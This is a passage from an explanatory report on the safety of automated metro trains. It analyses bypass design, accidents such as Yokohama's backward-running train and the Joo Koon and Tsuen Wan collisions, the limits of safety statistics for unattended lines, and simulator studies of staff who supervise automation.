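If staff take over only when the automation fails, accident rates per trip don't show which would do better at the same task. Suppose a line runs a million trips a year. The automation completes 999,000 of them and has one accident. It fails on the other 1,000, staff take over, and they also have one accident. The staff's accident rate per trip is about a thousand times the automation's, but they ran only trips that the automation could not have completed.

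For most of those trips, the realistic alternative to a takeover is to leave the train where it is. That would have been safe for Train 40, which was empty, but it would have closed the tunnel, and any trains caught behind it would have been carrying passengers. At Finchley Road the alternative was much better, because the passengers could have got off. The case against the human decision is therefore stronger in London and Sydney than in Kuala Lumpur, where somebody had to move the train eventually.

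The four cases show how takeovers can go wrong but not how often they do, because accidents get investigated, while a takeover that ends with a late train in a depot may leave no record that anyone looks at. A fair test would compare takeovers with one another by counting how often staff use a bypass, under what conditions, and how often it goes wrong. London Underground told the Office of Rail and Road that it could not do this for the cut-out without downloading the data from every train by hand. It also said there had been "very few, if any" similar events in the ten years before Finchley Road, although the Warren Street incident falls within that period.

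Blaming "human error" in general also fails to distinguish between the people involved. The Melbourne driver, who decided in seconds on a platform, should not have left, but engineers had chosen the timer and managers had kept it for years.

### Designing a bypass

The simplest safeguard is a speed limit, which the equipment can enforce whenever a bypass is on. On the braking figures used earlier, a train needs about 183 m to stop from 62 km/h, but about 9 m from 10 km/h. At 10 km/h, the 600 m from Finchley Road to West Hampstead would have taken about three and a half minutes, which is acceptable for a train that staff should be taking out of service anyway.

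Limiting the speed of a train whose automation has been bypassed gives less protection when another train is coming towards it. Even if the hostler in Kuala Lumpur had been crawling, Train 81 would still have been running automatically, without relying on anyone to see him. The American restricted-speed rule requires a train to be able to stop within half the distance its driver can see, which is enough for two approaching trains only if both follow it. If the other train may not be following it, the railway has to keep that train off the same stretch of track.

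Malaysia's investigators recommended that two hostlers travel on a manually driven train, with one watching for safety and compliance. A second hostler would help if the first forgot to report, but less if neither could read the markers in a dark tunnel. In Sydney, the train left with the door open even though two staff members and a control room were involved. A second person helps most when they have information that the first lacks, as the network control officer in Sydney did in 2015.

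The equipment also has to force the operator to ask for confirmation. London's rule relied on the operator knowing that he had turned the cut-out. Blocking an automatic start, as on the Central line, gives him a reason to call the control room even if he doesn't know what he has done. London Underground's current standard for trains requires this block. The ATSB describes other rail operators whose drivers must check the doors and get the control centre's authority before using an override, while the train records when the override was on and for how long. Those records would also provide the count that London lacks.

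Engineers usually try to make a bypass as narrow as possible, but the Jubilee line cut-out covered every door on the train. A switch for each doorway would have left the other doors protected. London Underground had considered this but preferred to empty the train and move it away, partly because running with one door out of use risks a delay at every stop. Sydney gives another reason for caution about narrow bypasses. Staff there apparently took only one door out of use, and because the rest of the train was working normally, it carried on at full speed with a full load of passengers. Even a narrow bypass should come with a condition, such as proof that the isolated door is locked shut.

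Automatic expiry is useful only if it restores the protection. When the ETCS override on European main lines expires, the emergency stop it suppressed is active again. Melbourne's timer did the opposite, so waiting long enough made the train less safe. The manual route reservation in Kuala Lumpur was itself a protection, so it should have stayed in place until Train 40 was back under control, however long that took.

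If a door bypass expired between stations, the train might brake and strand its passengers in a tunnel. Melbourne's new key switch avoids this by staying locked in the override position until somebody turns it back, but a driver who forgets to do so leaves the protection off for the next departure. A railway could instead have the bypass expire when the train stops at the next station, where passengers can get off. Staff would then have to ask for another bypass before going any farther.

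## Accidents in which the automation or the protection failed

In these four accidents, trains collided while the railways' protection was switched on. Nobody had isolated a door, overridden a limit or cancelled a route. Some of the safeguards depended on the same part or the same data, as at Fort Totten, where one false signal hid a stationary train from both ATP and the controllers.

### Two trains that hit the buffers

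In October 1993 a train on Osaka's New Tram, a rubber-tyred line, failed to stop at its terminus, Suminoekoen, and hit the end of the track, injuring more than 200 people. The suspected cause was a relay that failed to pass on the command to brake. ATP should then have stopped the train, but it could do so only if its own command reached the brakes without going through the faulty part. No staff were on board to apply the brakes.

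Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line had run without staff on its trains since 1994. At 8:15 pm on 1 June 2019, a train with 25 passengers was due to leave the terminus at Shin-Sugita, but it set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers eight seconds later at 25 km/h. The collision injured 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021). The board knew of no earlier case of an unattended train running backwards.

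The fault began in one of the two wires that carried the direction command to the motors. One was live for outbound travel and the other for inbound. The outbound wire had probably been rubbing against the sharp edge of a steel part of the car body since the train was built in 2013. During an outbound trip that began at 7:15 pm, it wore through, short-circuited and broke.

When both wires were dead, the motor controller kept the last direction it had received, whereas a fail-safe circuit would have stopped the train. The train therefore finished its outbound trip normally, then returned to Shin-Sugita using the inbound wire, which still worked. When the station equipment commanded the next outbound trip, neither wire was live and the controller still had "inbound" in its memory.

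The station equipment would not send a train off until the train had confirmed its direction. But the confirmation came from the circuit that selected the leading cab, which was working, rather than from the wires to the motors. The designers had originally planned to use the motor wires, but changed this because a train that slightly overshot its stopping point had to back up, and its motor direction would then have disagreed with the station's command and caused an error.

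The train also had a device to detect backward running, but the broken wire that sent the train the wrong way also disabled this device. It worked by comparing the rotation of the wheels with the direction indicated by the two motor wires. With both wires dead, it had no direction to compare with the rotation and did not apply the brakes.

ATP depended on the train's intended direction of travel, though not on that wire. It read its speed limit through an antenna in the leading car, which for an outbound train was at the end farthest from the buffers. The antenna was still in the departure section, where the limit was 40 km/h, and entered the section that protects the end of the track only after the train had pushed the buffers back by 86 mm. The buffers could withstand a collision at up to 10 km/h.

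Two dispatchers were watching every train and station on the line, but they had no warning before the train left. The first sign of trouble on their displays was its emergency brake coming on. By then the train had crashed, and the impact had probably triggered the brake by jolting a door open.

The board expects staff on a crewed train to notice backward running and stop it. At Shin-Sugita, an attendant would have had about 3 seconds to realise what was happening and press a button, assuming the train sped up and then braked at 1 m/s². At those rates a train covers the same distance slowing down as it did speeding up, so the total distance in metres is the square of the number of seconds before the brakes take effect. The train had 24.5 m of track behind it, which gives just under 5 seconds, and the brake delay used earlier takes up 2 of them.

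The parts of this system had good records elsewhere. Ordinary trains used the same kind of motor controller, but on those trains the command to apply power reached the motors only if a direction command was already present. The line's older trains had a similar direction circuit, but their motor controllers had no memory. The new trains dangerously combined this kind of circuit with a controller that had memory. The companies held 63 design meetings between 2008 and 2010 without discussing what would happen if a direction wire broke. The train's manufacturer considered the backward-running detector an important protection, while the company that supplied the detector considered it a secondary function.

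Drivers returned to the line for nearly three months. Officials attended tests of manual running on the night of 3 June and of automatic running on two nights in late August. In the meantime the operator changed the trains so that their motors draw power only when one of the direction wires is live and the emergency brake comes on if the train moves while both are dead. The confirmation sent to the station now comes from the motor wires. Japan's six other operators of unattended lines were already comparing the station's command with the direction at the motors.

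### Why two layers can be worth little more than one

A common-cause failure is a single event that defeats several safeguards. Suppose two protection layers each fail once in every 10,000 times the railway needs them. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in every 10,000 × 10,000 times, or once in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1% of each layer's failures come from something that also defeats the other, such as a shared wire or power supply. These shared failures happen once in every million demands (1% of one in 10,000). Independent failures that coincide add only about one in 100 million, so both layers fail together about once in every million demands, which is about a hundred times as often as if all their failures were independent.

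| Share of each layer's failures that defeat both | Both layers fail together |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million demands |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 |

Better components help less than one might expect. If engineers make both layers ten times more reliable and the overlap stays at 1%, the joint failure rate improves only tenfold, to about one in 10 million. With no overlap, it would improve a hundredfold. A third layer that shares the same weakness would add almost no protection.

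The 1% is only an illustration, and a railway would struggle to measure its own figure because, at one joint failure in a million demands, it could run for decades without one. Engineers therefore have to estimate the overlap by tracing what the layers share. Integrity levels do not remove this problem, because multiplying the targets for two functions is valid only if the functions fail independently.

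The overlap also depends on the fault. In Yokohama, the overlap between the motor controller and the backward-running detector was 100% for a broken outbound wire. The detector might have worked if the fault had been inside the motor controller and both wires had been intact.

### Joo Koon: a train without its protective zone

In 2017 Singapore's East-West Line used two signalling systems. Most of the line still had its old equipment, but the new Tuas West Extension used communications-based train control, in which trains report their positions by radio and computers keep a protective zone around each one. Singapore's officials call this zone a bubble. The trains drove themselves, with a driver in the cab.

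On the morning of 15 November, a train left its depot and headed east, away from the extension. According to *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*, Singapore politician Giam's commentary on the transport authority's findings, the train had two protective zones. It lost one because of an abnormal condition as it left the depot, and the other when it passed a trackside device at Clementi station. It then carried passengers west towards the extension without either zone.

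At about 8:18 am the train stopped at Joo Koon station to let its passengers off because of a signalling anomaly. Another train stopped 10.7 m behind it, according to a press report reproduced in ifonlysingaporeans' *Signal fault to blame for Joo Koon MRT collision* (2017). Bernama's *Train was run inadvertently without software protection* (2017) reports that at 8:20, before the front train could leave, the signalling system moved the rear train forward into it.

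Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision* quotes the authority's preliminary explanation that the rear train had registered the six-car train ahead as a three-car one. This would explain why the rear train moved, since the system could have treated the space occupied by the front train's last three cars as empty track.

The collision injured 37 people, including four staff (Khaw, 2018, *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). Khaw said the root cause was a flaw in the new software's logic, which could not handle a particular combination of failures. That combination arose from complications in running both signalling systems on one line.

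Both zones belonged to a signalling system from a single supplier, Thales, which had not expected a train to lose its protection in this way, so having two zones added less safety than it should have. The calculation above would give too low a figure for such a design if it counted the zones as independent.

Neither the control room nor the drivers knew that a train could lose its zone. According to Khaw (2018), in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, if they had known, the driver of the rear train could have switched to restricted manual driving or used the emergency stop to keep the train still. The train's log showed that the driver did not manage to apply the emergency brakes in time. On the same assumptions as for Yokohama, a gap of 10.7 m would have left the driver about 1.3 seconds to press the button after the train started moving.

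Staff had more time before that. They knew the front train had a signalling problem, which was why it was letting its passengers off, but they did not know the problem affected its protection. A rule to hold the train behind whenever the train ahead has an unexplained signalling fault would not have required that knowledge, but it would have caused delays, mostly for harmless faults.

Thales took full responsibility, Torque reported, and corrected the software. It also agreed to build a simulator in Singapore so the authority and the operator could test the system under local conditions before using it on passenger trains. Singapore separated the extension from the rest of the line until both could use the new signalling, and lengthened night closures to finish the work by mid-2018.

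### Tsuen Wan: the backup that lacked a safeguard

Hong Kong's railway operator, MTR, was replacing the signalling on seven lines. Its contractor was a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, and Thales's Canadian division supplied the train control technology. On the Tsuen Wan Line, three computers could control each of two zones. Computer A normally had control, and computer B kept an up-to-date copy of its data. Computer C, at another station with a separate power supply, was meant to restore service quickly if A and B both failed.

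All three had the same hardware and software. At first they also shared all their data, so corrupted data that stopped A and B could have stopped C as well. MTR's contract required the contractor to avoid a single failure that stopped all three, so in July 2017 the contractor changed the software so that C would rebuild some of the data from the trackside equipment instead of receiving it.

This included the data on conflict zones, which are places where tracks cross or join and only one train is allowed at a time. Because of a programming error, the routine that should have rebuilt this data did not run, and nothing in the software prevented C from taking over without the data. The backup lacked this basic protection because of an attempt to remove one common-cause failure.

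*2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019), a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper on the accident that includes MTR's own investigation, reports that MTR was practising for a failure of both A and B on 18 March 2019, after passenger service had ended for the night. At about 2:34 am staff switched the two computers off. C took over, cancelled all the routes and stopped every train, as intended. Controllers then had to send a separate command to each train to let it leave.

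At 2:41:32 a controller released a train from platform 2 at Central station. At 2:43:53 the controller lifted a restriction on the order in which trains used the platforms, so that a waiting train could enter platform 1. Eight seconds later C set conflicting routes for the two trains, and both moved off automatically towards the same crossover. The driver of the arriving train saw the other one and pressed the emergency button, but too late to prevent a collision. His train was travelling at 19 km/h and the other at 31 km/h, according to the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), Hong Kong's railway safety regulator. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

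An interlocking should have blocked the second route, but in the new system the computer that set the routes also did the interlocking, and it depended on the missing data. ATP needed the same data to keep the second train out. The line's old signalling gave no protection because MTR had isolated it for the drill.

The controllers had the power to release each train, but they could not check whether C had its conflict-zone data. Consultants to EMSD concluded that neither the controllers nor the drivers could reasonably have done more. The best time to prevent the accident was before any train moved, because all the trains were already standing still and C could have kept them there until it had that data.

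### Warnings before the drill

The contractor did not document that C would no longer receive the conflict-zone data, so nobody designed a test for it. Engineers had already tested the common software and did not repeat all the tests on C. EMSD found that neither the factory tests nor the track tests had fully simulated conflicting routes with C in control.

MTR had hired an independent safety assessor, which warned in October 2018 that weaknesses in the contractor's safety process could lead to an accident. In February and March 2019 the assessor said it did not believe the system fully met international standards. MTR postponed the opening of the new system by six months but continued the drills. The assessor's job was to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not whether it was safe to test.

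The experts disagreed about how seriously MTR should have taken this. Consultants on MTR's panel said they would have let the drill go ahead, given the safety documents the contractor had supplied. Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert who advised EMSD, noted that nobody had clearly told MTR that further testing carried an unacceptable risk. EMSD's other consultants gave more weight to the assessor's warnings, and found that people had mistaken a slide presentation for permission to hold the drill. EMSD itself said that MTR should have avoided relying too heavily on its contractor.

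The assessor had warned about the general quality of the software but had not identified this error. An additional code review, due in February 2019, was late, and EMSD's consultants thought it might have missed the error anyway. But the general warnings were a good reason to limit what the trains could do. MTR ran 34 trains that night to imitate the rush hour, although the original plan had been for four. Its panel was right that two trains were enough for a collision, but running more made it more likely that two would meet at a crossover.

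After the accident, MTR stopped testing the new signalling with moving trains. The contractor replaced the software team responsible and agreed to hire an independent software assessor. MTR extended its own assessor's job to cover tests on the track. It also promised to improve its simulator in Hong Kong, because full simulations had been possible only at the contractor's laboratory overseas. Testing on the line could resume only with the government's consent.

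### Why upgrades and tests expose these faults

Some railway software runs only when something else has failed. The error in computer C had been there for 20 months but could do no harm while A or B was in control. The drill created the rare condition that exposed it. If MTR had opened the line without such a drill, the same error might have caused a collision between full trains.

Accidents during tests are therefore partly a sign that the tests are finding faults. Still, faults that a simulator can reveal should be found there before people are on board. Engineers can only simulate situations they have thought of, however. Thales had not foreseen the sequence of failures at Joo Koon, so a simulator alone probably would not have revealed it.

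Upgrades also create combinations that neither the old system nor the new one had. Singapore's trains had to pass between two kinds of signalling. Hong Kong introduced communications-based control and a third computer at the same time, and Felix Schmid, another of EMSD's experts, thought those involved had not recognised how critical this combination was. Yokohama's accident happened in ordinary service, on a train that had covered about 522,000 km, but the design flaw dated from an upgrade in which the line replaced its original trains.

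By March 2019, Hong Kong had postponed the opening of the new signalling four times from its original target of May 2018. EMSD's consultants found that schedule and commercial pressure had contributed to the decision to begin testing on the track before the software was good enough.

During tests on another Hong Kong line, the East Rail Line, the traffic supervision system went blank and a train passed a red signal on 23 May 2020, and the interlocking shut down two days later, according to EMSD. In September, the day before the line's new signalling was due to enter service, MTR postponed it because of a fault that could send a train along the wrong route. International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review* traces the fault to a software link that the supplier had added to give controllers more information about faults on trains. The link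 was part of the supervision system, so a separate interlocking and ATP could still keep a misrouted train away from others, whereas on the Tsuen Wan Line the computer that chose the wrong route was also the one that should have blocked it.

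## What the safety statistics of unattended lines can show

Accident investigations explain how automated trains fail, but a railway deciding whether to keep staff on board also needs to know how often the trains fail. Calculating that rate requires a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, meaning how much the trains ran. Both figures are harder to find than one would expect, given the long history of unattended metros.

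### How much unattended running there is

*Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), counts 2,279 km of unattended (GoA4) metro in 60 cities at the end of 2023. All metros, attended and unattended, had 20,453 km in 202 cities and carried 58 billion passengers that year. Riyadh has since opened six unattended lines.

These figures measure size rather than safety. UITP's brief does not report deaths, injuries or delays, or count passengers on unattended lines separately. Route length is also a poor measure of exposure, because it stays the same whether a train passes every two minutes or every twenty. UITP collects the distances that trains and cars travel, but from too few metros to compare regions.

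Whether unattended lines look safer than average can depend on the measure. They made up 14% of the world's metro lines, 11% of the route length and 9% of the cars. If they had 10% of all metro accidents, they would look safer than average per line and per kilometre of route, but more dangerous per car. The length is also uncertain. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found only 1,686 km for the same year. Using that length would make the accident rate per kilometre 35% higher.

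Most of the experience is also recent. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km at the end of 2018, less than half the 2023 figure. UITP's year-end lengths from 2000 to 2023 add up to about 17,900 kilometre-years, more than half of them from the last six years. The record therefore comes mostly from young lines with new trains, and contains much less evidence about old wiring, worn parts and staff who have not driven by hand for decades.

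The distance run each year can be roughly estimated by assuming that a train passes every five minutes in each direction for 18 hours a day. Each kilometre of route would then carry 432 trains a day, or about 158,000 a year, and the 2,279 km would produce about 360 million train-kilometres a year.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a certain kind of accident happens at an average rate of r per train-kilometre, and each accident is independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in N train-kilometres is

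chance of no accident = e^(−r × N)

The chance of having no such accident in N kilometres falls to 5% when r × N is about 3, and it is lower still at higher rates. So if a railway has had no such accident in N kilometres, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/N.

For a clean record over 100 million train-kilometres, the limit is 3 accidents per 100 million, or one every 33 million. If every unattended line in the world had accidents at that rate, there would be about 11 a year on the estimate above. The true rate might be far lower, but the clean record cannot show whether it is.

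The limit is also far too loose to check the targets for protection equipment. At an average speed of 40 km/h, 100 million train-kilometres take 2.5 million hours. With no dangerous failure in that time, the upper limit is about 1.2 failures per million hours, roughly 1,200 times the target of one per billion hours for ETCS equipment on a train. To support that target from service alone, a railway would need three billion hours without a dangerous failure, so engineers rely on analysing the design.

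The calculation is also valid only if the railway stays the same. Hong Kong's faulty backup computer and Singapore's lost protective zones both came with new signalling, so safe kilometres run under the old equipment could not have revealed either. After a major software change, some of the old record no longer counts towards N, and how much to exclude is a matter of judgement.

### Honolulu's clean record

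In October 2026, the project director of Honolulu's Skyline told McMurray that no crash or injury had been associated with automation. The city and its federal funder publish enough about Skyline's service to test that claim.

The Federal Transit Administration's *2024 Annual Agency Profile* lists 2,379,168 car-miles for Skyline that year. HART (2026), the agency building the line, describes a fleet of four-car trains, so the trains covered about 595,000 miles (957,000 km). Dividing by car-miles instead of train-miles would make the railway look four times as safe.

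An extension that opened in October 2025 has since lengthened the line from 10.75 to 16 miles (17 to 26 km), according to Aloha State Daily's *Thousands turn out for Skyline's expansion, free-fare weekend* (2025). The timetable in the Hawaii Department of Transportation's *The Bus and Skyline* has a train every 10 minutes for most of the day, or about 2 million train-kilometres a year. Skyline had probably run about 4.2 million train-kilometres between its opening in June 2023 and the director's statement. On the earlier estimate, the world's unattended trains cover that distance in about four days.

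With no accident in 4.2 million train-kilometres, the upper limit on the accident rate is about 0.7 per million train-kilometres. At the present level of service, Skyline could therefore have a true rate of 1.4 automation-related crashes or injuries a year and, with some luck, still have reached October 2026 without one.

The record also can't show that Skyline is safer than a line with drivers. Suppose a line with drivers averages one injury from operator error every 10 million train-kilometres. It would still have about a 66% chance of running 4.2 million without one, as Skyline did.

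The trains carried few people who could have been hurt. Passengers travelled 5,244,236 miles in the federal figures, an average of about nine people per train. Civil Beat's *Honolulu rail riders face persistent station and elevator closures* (2026) puts total ridership at more than 5 million in the first three years, which is about as many people as the world's metros carry in 45 minutes.

The director's claim also depends on the words "associated with automation." In the Honolulu City Council's *Approving the Department of Transportation Services' Agency Rail Safety Plan*, the annual targets for Skyline are no deaths, at most four injuries and at most seven safety events, on about 600,000 planned train-miles. Under the plan's reporting rules, an injury can count if someone goes straight from the scene for medical treatment, even in a private car. These targets don't show how many people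 were hurt, but Skyline could have had four injuries every year without making the director's claim false, if none were associated with automation. Someone has to decide whether to blame automation when a door closes on a passenger or a train brakes hard and a standing passenger falls.

David King, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, told McMurray that automated transit has to keep a perfect record to keep the public's trust. Statistically, a first injury would matter less than that suggests, because it would raise the upper limit on the injury rate from about 0.7 to 1.1 per million train-kilometres while the railway itself stayed much the same.

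### Platform doors and other confounders

More mileage would narrow these limits, but a comparison with staffed lines would still be unfair. Besides having no driver, unattended lines tend to have newer trains and track, better fences and no level crossings. Two-thirds of their length is in Asia and the Pacific, so a worldwide comparison also mixes countries with different passengers and rules for reporting injuries.

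Platform doors probably matter most for people who fall or climb onto the track. According to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, an earlier UITP count found them at 85% of stations on automated lines. The invented figures below show how this can distort a comparison between unattended and staffed lines. They assume that unattended lines have 20% more falls than staffed lines, both at stations with doors and at stations without them, and that every station has the same number of departures.

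| | Staffed lines | Unattended lines |
|---|---|---|
| Falls per million departures, stations with doors | 1 | 1.2 |
| Falls per million departures, stations without doors | 10 | 12 |
| Share of stations with doors | 25% | 85% |
| Falls per million departures, all stations | 7.75 | 2.82 |

The unattended lines are 64% safer overall, although they are worse at each kind of station. A city that read only the last row might remove its drivers without installing the doors, and more people would then end up on the track than before. The raw comparison would exaggerate the benefit even if unattended lines were better at each kind of station.

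Trespass figures have a further problem, because a railway's equipment affects what it counts. The same article found intrusion detectors at 14% of the stations that had opened since 2006. Community of Metros' *Optimisation of Train Availability*, from a group of metros that compare their performance, found that such technology improves safety where there are no platform doors. But a line with detectors can log every person who steps onto the track, and sometimes a bird, while a line without them depends on someone noticing, so the better-protected line may well report more trespass.

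Lines classed as "unattended" can still have staff on their trains. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* found that some metros with GoA4 lines put an attendant on every train for other reasons, such as customer service, so their records can't show what happens when nobody is there. The Kuala Lumpur collision is also hard to classify, because it happened on an unattended line while a person was driving one of the two trains.

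### Lines that changed over

Comparing one line before and after it stops using drivers removes some of these differences, since the route and most of the passengers stay the same. But railways rarely remove drivers without making other changes at the same time. International Railway Journal reports that UITP advises combining new signalling with new or heavily modified trains and platform-edge protection, and converting when the old equipment is due for replacement anyway. That is sensible engineering, but it means a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of three or four improvements.

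On Paris Line 1, driver-operated and unattended trains shared the same tracks and platform doors for about a year. Comparing the two groups over that year would separate the effect of removing the driver from the effect of the doors, but not from the effect of the new trains. The comparison would work for frequent events such as door faults and delays, but serious accidents are too rare, because one line covers only a few million train-kilometres in a year.

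Shanghai's Line 10 is another useful case because its stations were already ten years old when it changed to unattended running in 2020. It had opened in 2010 with staff on its trains. But world metro ridership also fell by 40% in 2020 because of the pandemic, and emptier platforms would have reduced injuries with or without staff on the trains.

Osaka's New Tram shows why a single accident is weak evidence against unattended running. The line carried staff from 1981 to 1991, then ran without them, and its buffer collision came in 1993. Even if nothing similar happened in the staffed years, a single accident falling at random in those twelve years would land in the last two about one time in six. Stopping the count at the accident also makes unattended running look worse, because it leaves out any accident-free years that followed.

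The evidence on delays is somewhat better than on injuries, because delays happen every day. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* collected data on 23 lines through questionnaires and interviews with metros, and described evidence on service quality as scarce. A later Community of Metros study, from 2016, concluded that unattended lines are generally more reliable but that incidents can be harder to manage. A line can therefore have fewer faults and still lose more time. For example, a line that has 100 faults a year and clears each in 5 minutes loses 500 minutes. If automation cuts the faults to 60 but each takes 10 minutes because staff have to reach the train, the line loses 600 minutes.

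Outsiders can't easily check which of these effects is larger. According to Imperial College London's *Metro Benchmarking at the Transport Strategy Centre*, the metros in the group sign a confidentiality agreement, and information leaves the group only in anonymised form. Confidentiality probably makes the metros more candid with one another, but it also prevents a regulator in another city from matching a line's results to its doors, trains and staffing.

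Regulators are a more promising source because they can apply the same definitions to every railway they oversee. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Calendar Year 2025 Annual Report* covers both airport people movers and staffed railways. However, a shuttle between terminals is a poor proxy for a metro that runs for miles under a city.

### What accident counts leave out

An accident count for a staffed line includes the hazards that drivers failed to deal with and omits the ones they handled. Suppose a line with drivers has two collisions with objects on the track in ten years. If drivers prevent half of all such collisions, the line would have had four without drivers or any replacement for them. If drivers prevent 90%, it would have had 20. The accident record is the same in both cases, but without drivers the line would have five times as many collisions in the second case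 as in the first.

When successful interventions come to light, it is often because somebody wants to make a point with them. In Railway Technology's *London Underground*, Mick Whelan, the general secretary of ASLEF, describes a driver who made a final visual check and saw "a tiny hand reaching up from the track", although the automatic devices showed that the platform was clear. London Underground's Nigel Holness replied that the two could not be compared because a driverless network would have a different design. His objection was fair, since platform doors might have kept the child off the track. The case is still good evidence that a driver can catch something the equipment misses, but it doesn't show whether this happens once a year or once in 30 years.

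Near-miss counts have a similar weakness, because they depend on how hard a railway looks for near misses. Washington's engineers learned of the two emergency stops at Rosslyn because one engineer overheard a conversation. Sound Transit's *2025 Annual Safety Report* (2026) records that the Seattle operator, whose light rail trains have drivers, adopted a more structured approach to near-miss reporting that year. If its count now rises, the most likely explanation is that staff are reporting a larger share of the near misses that occur.

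The time a line spends in degraded operation is just as important, because that is when staff mostly take over. If a line spends 1% of its running time in degraded operation and has half of its accidents then, an hour of degraded running is 99 times as dangerous as a normal hour. If the share were 10%, it would be only nine times as dangerous. Without a record of those hours, a railway cannot tell whether its fallback procedures are a serious weakness.

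Ordinary reliability figures do not include those hours. The Honolulu Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of the Skyline Operations* (2025) found that Skyline was 99.2% reliable in its first six months, when five trains were in daily service. Civil Beat obtained records showing that stations went out of service more than 100 times between November 2025 and May 2026. Neither figure shows how long staff drove trains by hand, or how often they isolated a door or a protection system.

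These missing events would be more useful than accidents for comparing railways, because there are more of them. A railway with no accidents can calculate only an upper limit on its accident rate, but with 100 near misses of one kind it can estimate their rate to within about 20% and notice if the rate doubles after a software change. Washington's station overruns are common enough for such an estimate. To count interventions, a railway would have to log every time a driver or controller stopped an automatic train, then have someone check whether there was a real hazard. Without this check, a driver who often braked when there was no hazard would look like the safest one on the line.

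## Experiments and trials with people who supervise or drive from a distance

Railways rarely keep good records of how staff respond when automation fails. Researchers can instead stage failures in a simulator, or on a test train with a safety driver on board, and time what people do. These studies test few people, mostly in mild conditions, but they record responses that accident statistics leave out.

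### Responding to failures in a simulator

In the 1990s the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how automation might affect the drivers of high-speed trains. *Human Factors Phase III* (Lanzilotta and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment with 12 MIT students, none of whom worked as a train driver. After six hours of training, each completed three three-hour sessions on a simulated train running between two stations 50 km apart. In one session they drove manually. In another, cruise control held a speed they chose and a second system stopped the train at stations. In the third, an autopilot drove and they only had to watch for trouble. The researchers varied the order of the sessions.

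During the sessions, a brake reservoir would slowly lose pressure, one of the motors would cut out, or a car would get stuck on a level crossing ahead. The first two problems showed up only on the instrument panel. Each student faced all three problems six times.

| Average response time (slowest in brackets) | Manual | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pressure falling | 22.8 s (61.9 s) | 32.7 s (119.2 s) | 22.0 s (78.1 s) |
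| Motor cut out | 11.4 s (78.7 s) | 20.1 s (122.6 s) | 12.7 s (38.6 s) |
| Car stuck on a crossing | 4.1 s (14.8 s) | 4.1 s (14.8 s) | 5.1 s (17.4 s) |

Students seem to have noticed the two panel faults most slowly under partial automation. But their response times varied so much more in that mode that the researchers could not use the standard test for comparing averages, and they showed only that the times were more spread out. Even that result is somewhat uncertain, because the test for spread is sensitive to a few extreme values and each average is based on only 24 responses.

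Lanzilotta and Sheridan think the students were looking out of the window. Cruise control freed them from watching the speedometer, but they still had to follow the track to know when to change speed. With the autopilot on, they had nothing to do except look for faults. This is plausible, though the researchers inferred it from the response times and did not record where the students looked.

Automation made no clear difference to how quickly students reacted to a car stuck at a crossing. Cars could get stuck only at known crossings, so students knew when to pay attention. Students took a second longer to react under full automation. This may be chance, but a train at 300 km/h covers 83 m in a second, so a larger study would be worthwhile.

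The experiment provides little evidence about long, uneventful shifts, because each student dealt with 18 failures in nine hours, or one every half hour. Full automation was the mode in which nine of the 12 students felt least aware of what was happening, but it was also the most popular, with six students ranking it first.

### Vigilance, underload and practice

People who watch for a rare event tend to get worse at noticing it over time, which psychologists call vigilance loss. Underload means having too little to do to stay alert. Skill decay is the slower loss of an ability through lack of use.

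Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator therefore has to take over in abnormal conditions, when the job is hardest, but no longer does the routine work that kept the necessary skills fresh. Bainbridge also cited experiments suggesting that even a motivated person can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because its operators get the least practice.

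Suppose a driver works 1,000 hours a year on a train whose automation is unavailable 1% of that time. The driver gets ten hours of manual driving a year, nearly all of it when something is wrong. If the automation improves and is unavailable only 0.1% of the time, the driver gets one hour. Railways can make up for this with scheduled practice, as Washington's Metro did until it cancelled its weekly manual driving in 1995.

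The size of these effects among drivers at GoA2 is less clear. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, compared what drivers on Sweden's Iron Ore Line do now with what they would do at GoA2. Its researchers expect boredom, fading skills, slower reactions to faults and confusion about whether the driver or the machine is in control. They derived these risks from a task analysis and earlier literature, and say experts or field observations still need to confirm them.

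### More work in the control room

Automation can also create work for people far from the train. Europe's Rail tested this in a Dutch simulator with seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers (who set routes) and six network controllers (who change the timetable when trains are cancelled or diverted). Each team handled delays and a larger disruption, first with ordinary trains and then with every train running at GoA2. Afterwards, the participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

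| Average workload | Delays, ordinary trains | Delays, GoA2 | Disruption, ordinary trains | Disruption, GoA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The drivers' workload barely changed, while the controllers' rose. The increase was statistically significant for delays but not for the disruption.

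The extra work came mainly from a mismatch with Dutch procedures. When a train is late, a traffic controller normally changes when its route is set but not the timetable. The automated trains followed the planned times, so a network controller had to enter a new plan for each late train. The traffic software in the simulation did not detect or resolve conflicts between trains. Software that did both might remove some of the work, but the railway would still have to decide which controller is responsible for replanning.

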